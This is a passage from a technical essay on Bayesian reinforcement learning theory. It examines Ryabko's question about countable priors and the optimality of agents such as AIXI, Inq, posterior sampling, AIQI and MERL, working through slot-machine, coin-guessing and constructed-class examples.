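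The effective horizon must also be bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps always carry 99% of the remaining discount weight, so accurate forecasts for those steps are enough for the Bayes-optimal policy to do almost as well in the true environment as the best policy. The probability that Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy tends to 1, so the gap between Inq's value and the optimal value tends to zero with probability 1.

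A deterministic policy must commit infinitely often to exploring for a whole horizon, and its value drops each time. Inq avoids these drops because, even midway through an expedition, the probability that it continues is small. BayesExp and posterior sampling, by contrast, commit to whole blocks.

As its horizon grew, the learner would need accurate forecasts further ahead, and might not learn fast enough. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all of them, even if it randomises. Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, though it would be for a finite class of them.

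### A test in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and posterior sampling on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The discount factor was 0.99. The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

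Inq did about as well as BayesExp on both grids. It did about as well as posterior sampling on the smaller grid and outperformed it on the larger one. Cohen and colleagues think posterior sampling did worse there because the agent often draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. It then sees no reward within reach and moves at random, while Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new cells.

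If so, the result is mainly evidence about short planning horizons. With γ = 0.99, the next six steps cover only about 6% of the remaining discount weight, and covering 90% takes 230 steps. An agent that planned that far ahead would walk to where it believed the dispenser was. The paper also describes posterior sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues had left that question open.

### Agents that predict their own rewards

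Two results from Kim and Lee rely on a simpler form of exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability τ on every step. Their agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture over rules that predict rewards, rather than over environments. For each action, it predicts its own discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except on the random steps.

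The agent can't check a prediction until H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predicts only on every N-th step, so the result of its previous prediction is available before it makes the next one.

AIQI meets a relaxed standard, strong ε-optimality, under which the gap only has to shrink to about ε. The designer has to choose ε in advance, and a smaller ε requires a different agent that explores less. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a random action on at most one step in 1,000, at least 1,000 reward levels, predictions 66 steps ahead and at least 104 predictors. Because the random actions never stop, the theorem does not guarantee that any one agent's gap goes to zero.

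The proof resembles the one for posterior sampling. Every action has probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, so every short plan has some chance of occurring, and accurate predictions about the agent's own behaviour carry over to other plans. But that chance can be minute, and the theorem applies only in the limit. With two actions and the numbers above, the proof considers plans of up to 39 steps, and the lower bound on the probability of a 39-step plan is about 10⁻¹²⁹.

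It also requires a "grain of truth", a term from Kalai and Lehrer's work on learning in games, which means that the prior must give positive weight to the truth the agent is trying to predict. A learner with hypotheses about environments only needs the true environment to be on its list. AIQI has to predict the rewards of its own policy, and that policy depends on its predictions, so its list must include a correct description of the results of using that list.

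Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If one can estimate the environment and the predictors with such an oracle, the list contains what the condition requires.

The same problem arises when several Bayesian learners play a game, since each is part of the others' environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a strong form of the grain-of-truth condition, in which each player's prior gives a positive weight w to the environment that player faces. The true probability of any history is then at most 1/w times the mixture's, the same bound that makes mixtures work in passive prediction. Leike had already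 constructed a class with a grain of truth and shown that players who use posterior sampling over it converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing policy alone. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI.

Their other result concerns Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies, which models its own behaviour. It uses both mixtures to estimate the value of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof of its optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They add random actions at a fixed rate and prove ε-optimality without those assumptions, provided the two mixtures include the true environment and the agent's own policy.

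### What exploration costs

Posterior sampling uses a countably supported prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. If that is enough to make a learner Bayesian, every countable class of environments has a Bayesian learner that is optimal in mean, whatever positive weights its prior assigns. For optimality in mean, the condition in Ryabko's question, that some optimal learner exists, is therefore always met for these classes. With a bounded horizon, the same holds for strong optimality, because Inq is strongly optimal when its prior has finite entropy. Every countable class has such a prior, such as one with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which has an entropy of 2 bits.

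These learners can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent in expected reward under the prior. In the earlier example from Leike, the first machine always pays 0.99 coins, one of 100 others always pays 1 coin, and the rest pay nothing. Posterior sampling never uses the first machine, because every environment in the class has a better one, and it searches for that better machine however small the gain.

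With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, a Bayes-optimal gambler stays with the first machine and gets an expected discounted value of 0.99. A gambler who uses posterior sampling and redraws after every failure gets about 0.10. One who redraws only at the start of each 22-turn block gets about 0.01, because after a failure the gambler keeps pulling the same machine until the block ends.

The search eventually recovers its losses. If the gambler draws again after each failure, he loses about 49 coins on average before finding the best machine and then gains 0.01 coins per turn, so he needs about 4,900 turns to break even. With blocks of 22 turns, he needs about 108,000 turns. A Bayes-optimal gambler with a deadline of a million turns would also search, but one with γ = 0.9 gives practically no weight to rewards that far away.

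When there are no traps, most of the loss from exploring comes early. Kim and Lee prove that if a policy is strongly ε-optimal in every environment of a countable class, then for any δ > ε, its value under the posterior mixture eventually stays within δ of the Bayes-optimal value. Inq satisfies this condition for every ε > 0, so its choices become nearly Bayes-optimal given the evidence it has collected.

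In environments with traps, exploration can do permanent harm. Suppose a dogmatic prior gives 91% of the weight to its punishing environment. A posterior-sampling learner draws some other environment 9% of the time, so it eventually departs from the policy that the prior favors. If the punishing environment is the true one, the learner then never gets another reward. Otherwise, it escapes a poor policy that a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior would have followed forever.

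The choice of prior can also reduce the reward lost to exploration. AIXI's class of environments contains its own mixture ξ, and Leike and colleagues point out that the prior can give ξ a weight arbitrarily close to 1. With a weight of 99%, posterior sampling follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99% of draws, and the remaining draws still provide enough exploration for optimality in mean. The expected reward under the mixture can then be arbitrarily close to the maximum, but a learner that explores so rarely may take far longer to correct a mistaken belief.

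## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Ryabko asked whether a Bayesian learner with a countable prior can always match a learner that is optimal throughout C. His wording leaves open where the prior may put its weight, which policy counts when several maximise expected reward, and whether learners may choose actions at random. Under some readings the answer is trivially yes, and under others it is no for reasons that have little to do with priors. The arguments below are short derivations, not published theorems, except where a source is credited.

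### Whether the prior may lie outside the class

Let π be any deterministic learner, and suppose that rewards are 0 or 1. Define an environment E as follows. While the agent's actions match those of π, every combination of observation and reward is equally likely on each turn, so the expected reward is 1/2. From the first turn on which the agent departs from π, the reward is always 0.

Suppose a prior puts all its weight on E. As long as the agent has followed π, continuing to do so is worth an average of 1/2 per turn, and any other action is worth nothing. So π's action is the only optimal one, whether the agent has a deadline, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average. Every response is possible under E while the agent follows π, so nothing in the true environment can contradict the prior. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore behaves like π in every environment. If π is optimal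 throughout C, this agent is too, even though its prior contains only one hypothesis.

Suppose π is the rule of the gambler who reserves turns 1, 4, 9 and so on for experiments with two slot machines. An agent with the prior on E follows the same rule, but only because it expects any departure from the rule to end all payouts. After a million pulls of a machine that pays 70% of the time, the agent still believes the next pull has a 1/2 probability of paying. Bayes' rule never changes the agent's beliefs, and all the learning comes from π, which compares the two machines' records.

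For any policy π and any fixed deadline, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make a Bayesian agent follow π until that deadline, while still giving positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class.

The same trick is even simpler in passive prediction. A predictor is itself a process, so any predictor ρ is a mixture whose only member is ρ. If the prior could include processes outside C, the prediction theorem would reduce to the tautology that if some predictor works, then that predictor works. The theorem is nontrivial because the mixture must consist of members of C.

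The requirement that the prior contain only members of C also matters for Ryabko's negative theorem in *Things Bayes can't do*, which concerns data from outside C. The theorem would be false without this requirement, because the predictor that succeeds in that setting is also a countable mixture, but with some members outside C. It mixes three parts equally: a coin that gives ones with probability 1/3, uniform guessing among the three symbols, and a countable mixture of sequences that end in 2s forever.

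It is therefore natural to read the 2010 question as asking for a prior on C. This reading rules out the trick for the pairs of slot machines but not for the class of all computable deterministic environments, because a prior on that class can encode a policy that already works, as shown earlier.

### Whether some or every Bayes-optimal policy must succeed

A mixture can have more than one Bayes-optimal policy. Meulemans and colleagues allow for this by defining a set of optimal policies for each environment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI may break ties between equally good actions arbitrarily. How it breaks them doesn't matter if the only aim is to maximise expected reward under the prior, but two policies that tie under the prior can perform very differently in an environment the prior gives no weight.

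Suppose first that the question asks only for some Bayes-optimal policy that succeeds throughout C. Under the long-run average standard, the answer is then always yes. Let π be self-optimizing for C, so that in every environment ν in C it reaches the best long-run average, V*(ν). Under any countable prior on C, its expected long-run average is

Σ w(ν) · V*(ν)

No policy can exceed V*(ν) in any environment ν, so no policy can have a higher expected average than the optimal learner π. Therefore, π is Bayes-optimal for every countable prior on C, including one that puts all its weight on a single environment that has nothing in common with the true one.

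A deadline or a discount doesn't always prevent this. Let C be the class of all pairs of odds for two slot machines, and put all the prior weight on the pair in which both machines pay half the time. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, including the one with reserved turns and the one that always pulls machine A.

The alternative is to require that every Bayes-optimal policy succeed. Under the long-run average standard, this requirement fails even for guessing coin tosses. Let C be the class of all coins, and let each correct guess earn a reward of 1. An optimal learner exists, because a gambler who always guesses the side that has come up more often so far reaches the best average, the larger of p and 1 − p, for every bias p.

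Take any countable prior on C, and let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be the biases on its list. Define a policy β that, after n tosses, compares the share of heads so far with the first ⌊log₂ n⌋ biases. If at least one of them is within n^(−1/3) of the observed share, β guesses the side that has come up more often. Otherwise it guesses the side that has come up less often.

If the true bias is on the list, β eventually checks it. The share of heads also eventually stays within n^(−1/3) of the true bias, because random fluctuations shrink faster, roughly like 1/√n. From some point on, β therefore always guesses the more frequent side and reaches the best average. This holds for every bias on the list, so β is Bayes-optimal.

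The tolerance n^(−1/3) shrinks much faster than the number of biases checked grows. After a trillion tosses, β checks 39 biases, and the values within the tolerance of any of them cover less than 1% of the range from 0 to 1. For all p not on the list, except a set of total length zero, there is a toss after which none of the biases checked ever fits. From then on, β guesses the wrong side every time unless p is exactly 1/2.

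Suppose the list contains the rational biases in order of increasing denominator, and the true bias is 1/π (about 0.318). The bias 1/3 fits until about 300,000 tosses. After that no bias fits, so β keeps guessing heads and is right 32% of the time instead of 68%. For any particular p that is neither on the list nor equal to 1/2, a cutoff that grows slowly enough makes β fail in the same way.

The mixture's forecasts are good, so the problem comes from the standard of optimality. A mixture of coins with rational biases gives probability zero to sequences whose share of heads tends to an irrational number. Changing a policy's behaviour on those sequences doesn't change its expected long-run average under the mixture, so a policy can do anything on them and still count as optimal, even though the true coin may produce one.

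A deadline removes this freedom, because every sequence of m tosses has positive probability under the mixture and so each guess affects the expected total. The guesses don't affect the tosses, so a Bayes-optimal gambler must guess the side with the higher probability under the mixture. The expected reward lost on any guess is at most twice the gap between the forecast and p, and the average gap tends to zero for every p. So every Bayes-optimal policy with a deadline approaches the best average for every coin, including those not on the list.

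A similar issue affects a result in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. Decision theorists call a predictor a Bayes rule for a prior if no other predictor has a lower expected loss under that prior. The book applies this term to the long-run average loss and states a "complete class theorem": for every predictor ρ, some Bayes rule with a countable prior does at least as well as ρ on every process in C.

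Taken literally, the theorem has an easy proof. Mixing ρ in equal parts with any member μ of C gives a predictor whose average loss on μ tends to zero, so it is a Bayes rule for the prior that puts all its weight on μ. On every other process, its total loss is at most one bit more than ρ's. The book instead derives the theorem from its stronger result that a mixture of members of C alone can match ρ.

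Even with a deadline, some priors make every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter construct such an "indifference prior" for any deadline m, and it gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. When the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, every program for their universal machine begins with m extra bits, one for each turn. The machine reverses the agent's action on a turn if that turn's bit is 1. These bits are random under the prior, so the rest of the program receives a random series of actions whatever the agent does.

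Each deadline needs a different machine, because every program must be longer than m bits. In Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, by contrast, the weights stay fixed as the deadline grows. The proof covers every policy that maximises expected reward, so ties between such policies are not a problem in countable classes that meet the theorem's conditions. For uncountable classes, the question should be whether there is one fixed prior under which every Bayes-optimal policy succeeds.

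### Whether learners may randomise

Ryabko and Hutter define policies that may be random but then consider only deterministic ones, on the grounds that some deterministic policy always maximises value. This restriction loses no generality when the class is countable and the standard is the long-run average.

If a randomised learner is self-optimizing for a countable class, some deterministic learner is too. The randomised learner could draw all its random numbers in advance and store them in a table. For each environment, the tables that lead to failure have total probability zero. Because there are only countably many environments, the tables that fail in at least one of them also have total probability zero, so almost every table works in all of them. A learner that uses one such table is deterministic. Randomness can matter under other standards, since Inq's strong optimality in the class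 of all computable environments depends on it.

The argument fails for uncountable classes, because every table may fail in some environment even if almost no tables fail in any given environment. In the following example, the gambler chooses between two arms. Arm a always pays 1/2, and arm b pays θₜ on turn t, where θ is a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s. The gambler sees only the payout of the arm they pull. The class C contains every θ in which the long-run share of ones is either 0 or 1. The best long-run average payout is 1/2 if the share is 0, and 1 if the share is 1.

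A gambler who follows this randomised rule always succeeds. On turn t, the gambler tests arm b with probability 1/√t, independently of everything else. On all other turns, the gambler pulls b if more than half of the tests so far have paid, and a if not. The gambler makes about 2,000 tests in the first million turns, and the share of turns spent on tests tends to zero.

Suppose the long-run share of ones is 1, but 1% of the first million turns are zeros. At worst, these are the first 10,000 turns, when tests are most frequent, and they contain about 200 of the 2,000 tests. As the share of zeros shrinks, so does the share of tests that fail. The same holds with zeros and ones swapped, so with probability 1 the gambler eventually makes the right choice on every turn without a test. This gambler is therefore self-optimizing for C.

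**Why every deterministic learner fails.** Run a deterministic policy and let b pay 0 every time the policy pulls it. This fixes the turns on which the policy pulls b. There are two cases:

- If the share of those turns tends to zero, let θ be 0 on exactly those turns and 1 on all others. The share of ones in θ is 1, so the best average is 1, but the policy only ever receives 1/2 or 0.
- If the share doesn't tend to zero, let θ be 0 on every turn. The best average is then 1/2, and the policy keeps falling short of it by a fixed amount because it pulls b too often.

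In both cases θ belongs to C, and the policy receives exactly the rewards used to construct it.

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* gives a similar argument that no forecaster can predict all binary sequences, but randomising doesn't help against it. A forecast is already a probability, and the construction of the bad sequence uses only that number. With the two arms, the construction requires knowing in advance which turns the gambler will use for tests. This is impossible when the tests are random, because θ is fixed before the gambler draws them.

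How this example bears on Ryabko's question depends on which learners count. If only deterministic learners count, none is optimal throughout C, so the question doesn't arise for this class. If randomised learners count, an optimal one exists. It is Bayes-optimal for every countable prior on C, but by the argument with tables, each such prior also has a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy, and that policy fails for some θ. The answer is then yes if the question requires only that some Bayes-optimal policy succeed for every θ, and no if it requires that all of them do.

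A deterministic gambler who knows the deadline m can avoid the problem by pulling b on the first √m turns, then continuing with b if more than half of those pulls paid and switching to a otherwise. For any θ in C, the share of ones in the first √m turns tends to 0 or 1 as m grows, so the decision is right for every large enough m. With a million turns, the test takes 1,000 pulls and costs at most 500 coins. This gambler could fail at every deadline only if b paid nothing on the first √m turns for every m, but then b would never pay and switching to a would be right.

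In other classes, randomness helps even with a deadline. Suppose arm b can switch between paying on almost every turn and paying on almost none, and each period between switches is much longer than all the time before it. A test at the start gives no information about later periods, so the gambler must keep testing. With frequent random tests, the gambler detects each switch quickly and can still spend a vanishing share of turns on testing.

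For any sequence of deterministic policies, one for each deadline, we can choose θ to defeat infinitely many of them. Suppose b has stopped paying. If the policies for some long deadlines then pull b on only a tiny share of turns, we start a new paying period before one of these deadlines and let b pay on every turn except when that deadline's policy pulls it. We then let b stop paying again and repeat with a much longer deadline. If at some stage no such deadlines remain, we let b stop paying permanently, and the policies waste a fixed share of their turns on it.

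### A version of the question with content

These examples suggest this version of Ryabko's question. Suppose there is a deterministic policy πₘ for each deadline m, and in every environment of C the expected average reward of πₘ over m turns approaches the best possible as m grows. Is there a prior on countably many members of C under which the expected average reward of every Bayes-optimal policy for deadline m also approaches the best possible in every environment of C as m grows?

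This is the standard that *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses for average reward, extended to classes that may be uncountable. Hutter, too, states this part of his theory for deterministic policies. The condition has to exclude randomised learners because a mixture with a deadline always has a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy. If randomised learners were allowed, the answer for the class where arm b can switch would be no for every prior, simply because no deterministic policy can match random tests.

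The answer to this version is yes for countable classes, by Hutter's theorem, under any prior that gives every member positive weight. The answer is also yes for the class of all coins, although that class is uncountable. A fixed discount would leave less of the question open, because the answer is then no even with only two environments, as in the example of the gambler with a safe and a risky machine.

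For an uncountable class, the prior also has to cover every history that could occur. If the true environment produced a history to which the mixture gives probability zero, Bayes' rule would divide by zero, and every later action would count as Bayes-optimal. A countable prior can always avoid this when the sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite, because there are then only countably many finite histories, and the prior can give positive weight to one member of C for each history that C allows. The safety component of the forecasting mixture in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* is built in much the same way. For an agent that acts, such a prior ensures only that the Bayes-optimal policy is defined after every possible history, and the agent may still choose badly.

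## Uncountable classes of reactive environments

Hutter's theorem settles the sharpened question for countable classes. For uncountable ones, the answer depends on the class. A suitable countable prior still works for two slot machines with arbitrary odds, but every countable prior fails for another class, described at the end of this section. Both results, and the closeness condition presented before them, rest on short derivations rather than published theorems.

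### Where Hutter's inequality stops

Hutter's bound on the shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy β divides by the prior weight of the true environment, so it gives no bound for an environment ν that the prior leaves out. For the slot machines, a countable prior leaves out all but countably many pairs of odds.

The KL inequality behind Ryabko's prediction theorem lets a listed process stand in for a nearby one that the prior omits. To use a listed environment λ as a stand-in for an omitted environment ν, we also need to know that if β does well in λ, it does well in ν.

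### Environments that are close for every policy

One way to guarantee this is to require that λ and ν give nearly the same reward to every policy. Let Vₘ(π, ν) be the expected average reward of policy π over m turns in ν, and let V*ₘ(ν) be the highest such average. Suppose that for every ν in C and every ε > 0, the list contains an environment λ such that, for all large m and all policies π,

| Vₘ(π, ν) − Vₘ(π, λ) | ≤ ε

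Suppose also that some sequence of policies is self-optimizing for the listed environments. By Hutter's theorem, the shortfall of β in λ then tends to zero. Moving from ν to λ changes β's own reward by at most ε and the best possible reward by at most ε, so

V*ₘ(ν) − Vₘ(β, ν) ≤ V*ₘ(λ) − Vₘ(β, λ) + 2ε

The right side is eventually below 3ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, β is self-optimizing in ν as well.

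For example, suppose a casino has two known pairs of machines and, before play starts, picks the first pair with unknown probability q and the second otherwise. There is one environment for each q, so the class is uncountable. The expected reward of any fixed policy is a weighted average of its rewards on the two pairs, so changing q by 0.01 changes the policy's expected average reward by at most 0.01 coins per turn. A list of all rational q therefore satisfies the condition.

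The condition is too strong for coins. Suppose each correct guess earns a reward of 1, the true probability of heads is 1/π (about 0.318), and the list contains a coin with bias 1/3. A policy could watch 100,000 tosses, then always guess tails if the share of heads was above 0.326 and always guess heads otherwise. It would then guess correctly 67% of the time if the bias is 1/3, but only 32% of the time if the bias is 1/π, with fewer than one exception in a million runs. If a listed coin's bias is closer to 1/π, the policy has to watch for longer, but its long-run rewards on the two coins still differ by about 0.36.

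So no listed coin is close to the true one for every policy, although every Bayes-optimal policy with a deadline succeeds on every coin. The condition fails because of a policy that uses its knowledge to do badly, and a Bayes-optimal gambler has no reason to follow that policy.

### Two slot machines with arbitrary odds

For the two slot machines, we can combine the KL inequality with Hutter's. The first shows that the mixture predicts the payouts of the machine the gambler is pulling, and the second shows that the gambler does not neglect the other machine.

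The prior treats the machines as independent. For each machine, it gives level j = 1, 2, 3, … a weight proportional to 1/j² and spreads that weight evenly over the multiples of 2⁻ʲ from 0 to 1. With these slowly falling weights, a machine's total forecasting error over m pulls grows only slightly faster than ½ log₂ m. For probabilities near 1/2, the total is at most about 18 bits over a million pulls.

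Suppose that A is the better machine, that neither machine's odds are on the list, and that the gambler has a long deadline m.

1. **The truth about A keeps enough weight.** While the gambler has pulled A at most K · log m times, for some large constant K, a listed bias very close to A's true odds explains the results almost as well as the truth does. Its posterior weight almost certainly stays above m^(−0.05). Pulls of B do not affect it.
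2. **Under that hypothesis, the gambler would soon return to A.** A rival could pull each machine m^(2/3) times and then keep the better one, which loses at most about m^(2/3) coins whatever the odds. Hutter's inequality, with posterior weights, divides this by m^(−0.05). So if the listed bias were correct, the gambler would lose at most about m^0.72 coins, and would almost certainly pull A again within m^0.8 turns.
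3. **The gambler does the same in the true environment.** Until the next pull of A, all the evidence comes from B. The whole run contains about m^0.2 stretches of m^0.8 turns. The total error in forecasting B is of order log m, so in nearly all of these stretches the mixture's forecasts for B are almost exact. The gambler therefore returns to A in nearly all of them.
4. **A few pulls of A are enough.** Because m^0.2 grows faster than log m, A receives its K · log m pulls within any fixed share of the m turns, however small. Once both machines have that many pulls, the posterior probability that B is better is below 1/m². Another pull of B then loses a fixed amount on average, and what it might reveal is worth at most about 1/m coins.

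The gambler therefore stays with A, and the average reward approaches the best possible for every pair of odds. This holds for every Bayes-optimal policy under the prior, since the argument doesn't depend on how ties are broken. With a fixed discount the second step fails, because a gambler who looks only a few turns ahead has no time to make up the reward lost during a long test.

### Markov decision processes

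Learners exist for much larger classes with real-valued parameters. Ryabko and Hutter cite an algorithm by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour that is optimal for every finite, connected Markov decision process, even if the learner sees only part of the state. They say this is apparently the largest class anyone had considered. Other algorithms use optimism, acting as if the most rewarding environment still compatible with the data were the true one. Neither approach maximises expected reward under a prior.

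Hutter's result for Bayes-optimal policies covers only countable classes of ergodic processes. One such class, the processes with rational transition probabilities, comes arbitrarily close to every ergodic process, and Hutter considers it rich enough in practice. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* also states, without proof, that the result extends to all ergodic processes under mild conditions if the prior is smooth. It does not claim this for a countable prior that leaves out the true process.

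Posterior sampling has regret bounds for multi-armed bandits and finite Markov decision processes, but many of them apply only to Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. An environment with zero prior weight contributes nothing to that average, so the bound would hold even if the learner failed completely in that environment.

### Finite and compact classes

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) drop the assumption that the environment has states or parameters. Their learner, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), receives a list of N arbitrary environments that includes the true one. Rewards are discounted geometrically. The aim is to limit the number of turns on which the learner's value is more than ε below the best value attainable from its current history.

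MERL keeps a list of plausible environments. On each turn, it considers every policy that is optimal for some environment on the list and finds the one for which two environments' predicted rewards differ most. If the difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for a whole horizon and records how far the actual reward was from each prediction. Otherwise the predictions are close enough, and MERL takes one step of the optimal policy for the first environment on the list. It removes an environment once its prediction errors add up to more than chance would explain. MERL has to compare total rewards because no history ever repeats in a general environment, so it can't estimate the probabilities of individual outcomes by counting.

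In the earlier example with a safe and a risky machine, the Bayes-optimal gambler with γ = 0.9 can permanently quit the risky machine after two failures. The total discounted reward of using that machine differs by about five coins between the good and bad environments. With ε = 0.1, MERL therefore pulls the risky machine for 67 turns at a time until it can rule out one of the two environments.

With high probability, the number of bad turns is at most of order

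N / ( ε² (1 − γ)³ )

apart from logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches it up to such factors. The growth in proportion to N recalls the factor 1/w in Hutter's inequality, which equals N when all N environments have equal weight.

The result extends to infinite classes that are compact in a suitable topology. N then becomes the number of environments needed to come within ε of every member of the class. For two slot machines and γ = 0.9, changing both odds by 0.001 changes the total discounted reward of any policy by at most 0.1 coins. A grid of about 250,000 pairs of odds is therefore enough for ε = 0.1. For non-compact classes, no finite bound exists in general.

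With a fixed discount, environments can easily be close under every policy, because too few turns matter for an agent to tell similar odds apart. But a fixed discount also lets a Bayes-optimal agent stop exploring too soon. MERL avoids this with its exploration rule, so the theorem gives an agent that learns but not a Bayes-optimal policy.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

According to the 2023 monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, statistical learning, which is passive, has to a first approximation a single algorithm, whereas in interactive problems the difficulty of a class cannot be separated from the choice of algorithm. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures both together.

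*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for problems with T separate rounds. In each round the learner makes a decision π, which can be a single action or a complete policy for an episode of fixed length. A model M gives the probabilities of the resulting reward and observations. Every round starts afresh, so a mistake never affects later rounds. This is much more restrictive than Ryabko's setting, where the environment's responses may depend on the entire history.

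Let f_M(π) be the expected reward of π under M, and let π_M be the best decision for M. Given a guess G about the true model, the DEC is

dec(c, G) = min over p, max over M in C, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − c · H²(M(π), G(π)) ]

where the learner draws π from the distribution p. H² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. The first two terms are the regret of the decision. The last term rewards decisions whose results would show that the guess is wrong, and the number c sets how much that evidence counts.

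The safe machine always pays half a coin, and the risky one pays a coin with probability 0.8 or 0.3. If the learner guesses 0.3 and pulls the risky machine with probability q, its regret is 0.2q when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the regret is 0.3(1 − q), and the evidence term c · 0.272q is subtracted from it. For c = 10, the two cases balance at q = 0.093, and the DEC for this guess is 0.019. For c = 100, q is 0.011 and the DEC is 0.0022. Since q stays positive however large c is, the learner never stops testing a machine it believes to be bad.

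The algorithm, called Estimation-to-Decisions, repeats three steps. It estimates the model from the data so far, finds the distribution p that attains the minimum for that estimate, and draws a decision from p. By the definition of the DEC, its regret satisfies

regret ≤ T · (largest DEC over the possible estimates) + c · (total estimation error)

A Bayesian mixture that gives equal weight to each of N models keeps the expected estimation error below ln N. With the two machines, 10,000 rounds and c = 56, the expected regret is at most about 77 coins.

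The KL argument therefore still bounds the estimation error in the proof. The bound depends on log(1/w), as in forecasting, because the algorithm chooses how to explore by a worst-case calculation rather than by maximising expected reward under the mixture. The bound also depends on the size of the class through the DEC, which is of order A/c for A unrelated machines.

For an infinite class, Foster and colleagues replace ln N with the smallest value, over all ε, of

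ln N(ε) + ε²T

where N(ε) is the number of models needed to come within Hellinger distance ε of every model in C, for every decision at once. For d real parameters this grows roughly like d · ln T. Coins satisfy this kind of closeness because it compares the results of single rounds, so it doesn't matter that a policy can tell two biases apart over many rounds.

They also prove a lower bound on regret. For any large enough c, no learner can have regret much below the smaller of T · DEC and c, where the DEC is computed only over models near the guess. Under some regularity conditions, and if the estimation term grows more slowly than some power of T with exponent below 1, the two bounds together imply that regret can stay below Tᵖ for some p < 1 exactly when the DEC falls at least as fast as some power of 1/c.

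This is learnability at a uniform rate, which is a stronger requirement than Ryabko's. Suppose there are infinitely many levers and at most one of them gives a reward. A learner who tries them in order eventually finds the rewarding lever if there is one, so its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment. But no fixed number of rounds is enough to find that lever in every environment, and if the guess is that no lever gives a reward, the DEC equals 1 for every c.

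Some gaps remain between the upper and lower bounds. For linear bandits in d dimensions, the DEC gives a lower bound of order √(dT), while the true rate is d√T. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) tightens other parts of the theory but doesn't remove the estimation term. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) traces the gap to the proof of the lower bound, which compares only two models at a time and so can't capture the difficulty of estimating many parameters.

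A theorem in the 2021 paper shows that, with finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes, the lowest worst-case regret over T rounds equals the highest Bayesian regret, over all priors, of a Bayes-optimal learner that knows the prior. The prior that gives this highest regret can change with T. In forecasting, Ryabko's proof combines separate lists for every length into one mixture with little added loss, but for a learner that acts, combining priors can change which actions are optimal.

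### A class that defeats every countable prior

The following class has a simple learner that succeeds everywhere, but no countable prior on the class can match it.

Time is divided into stages, and stage j lasts 2ʲ turns. Lever a always pays half a coin. Lever b pays nothing for its first 2ʲ/j (rounded up) pulls in stage j. After that, b pays one coin per pull if the stage is rich and nothing if it is poor. The last observation of each stage shows whether it was rich or poor, whatever the learner did. An environment is a fixed sequence of rich and poor stages. A quiet period is a run of poor stages from some stage n to stage 2n − 1, and C contains every sequence with infinitely many quiet periods.

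A learner can test b at the start of every stage and return to a if b doesn't start to give reward. The test takes up only 1/j of stage j, which is 5% of stage 20, so the average loss tends to zero in every environment. The class therefore meets the condition in the sharpened question, even with a single deterministic policy for all deadlines.

A Bayes-optimal policy whose deadline is the end of stage j pulls a throughout the stage if the posterior probability that the stage is rich is below 1/j. Testing b loses half a coin on each of 2ʲ/j turns, and gains half a coin on each remaining turn if the stage is rich, so below that probability the test loses money on average. The test also provides no useful information for later stages, because the result appears at the end of the stage anyway. If the stage is rich, the policy's average reward at the deadline is about 1/4 below the best possible.

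For any countable prior on C, we can construct an environment in C where this happens infinitely often:

1. Start with any listed environment and copy it through one complete quiet period. Its weight is positive, so the mixture gives its whole infinite sequence a positive probability. The probabilities that the mixture gives to a departure from the sequence therefore have a finite sum.
2. Continue to a later quiet period, from stage n to stage 2n − 1, in which those probabilities add up to less than 1/2. At least one of its n stages then has a probability below 1/(2n) of being rich, which is less than 1/j. Make that stage rich. The Bayes-optimal policy doesn't test it.
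3. Switch to a listed environment that agrees with everything so far, and repeat from the first step.

If the third step finds no such environment, the history has probability zero under the prior. Every later action is then Bayes-optimal, including pulling *a* forever, which fails if infinitely many later stages are rich. If the third step always finds one, the construction never ends. The resulting environment has infinitely many quiet periods, so it belongs to C, and the Bayes-optimal policies fall about 1/4 short at infinitely many deadlines.

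The answer to the sharpened question is therefore no for uncountable classes in general. Posterior sampling doesn't help if it draws a new environment at the start of each stage, because at each critical stage the probability that it draws an environment with a rich stage is less than 1/j.

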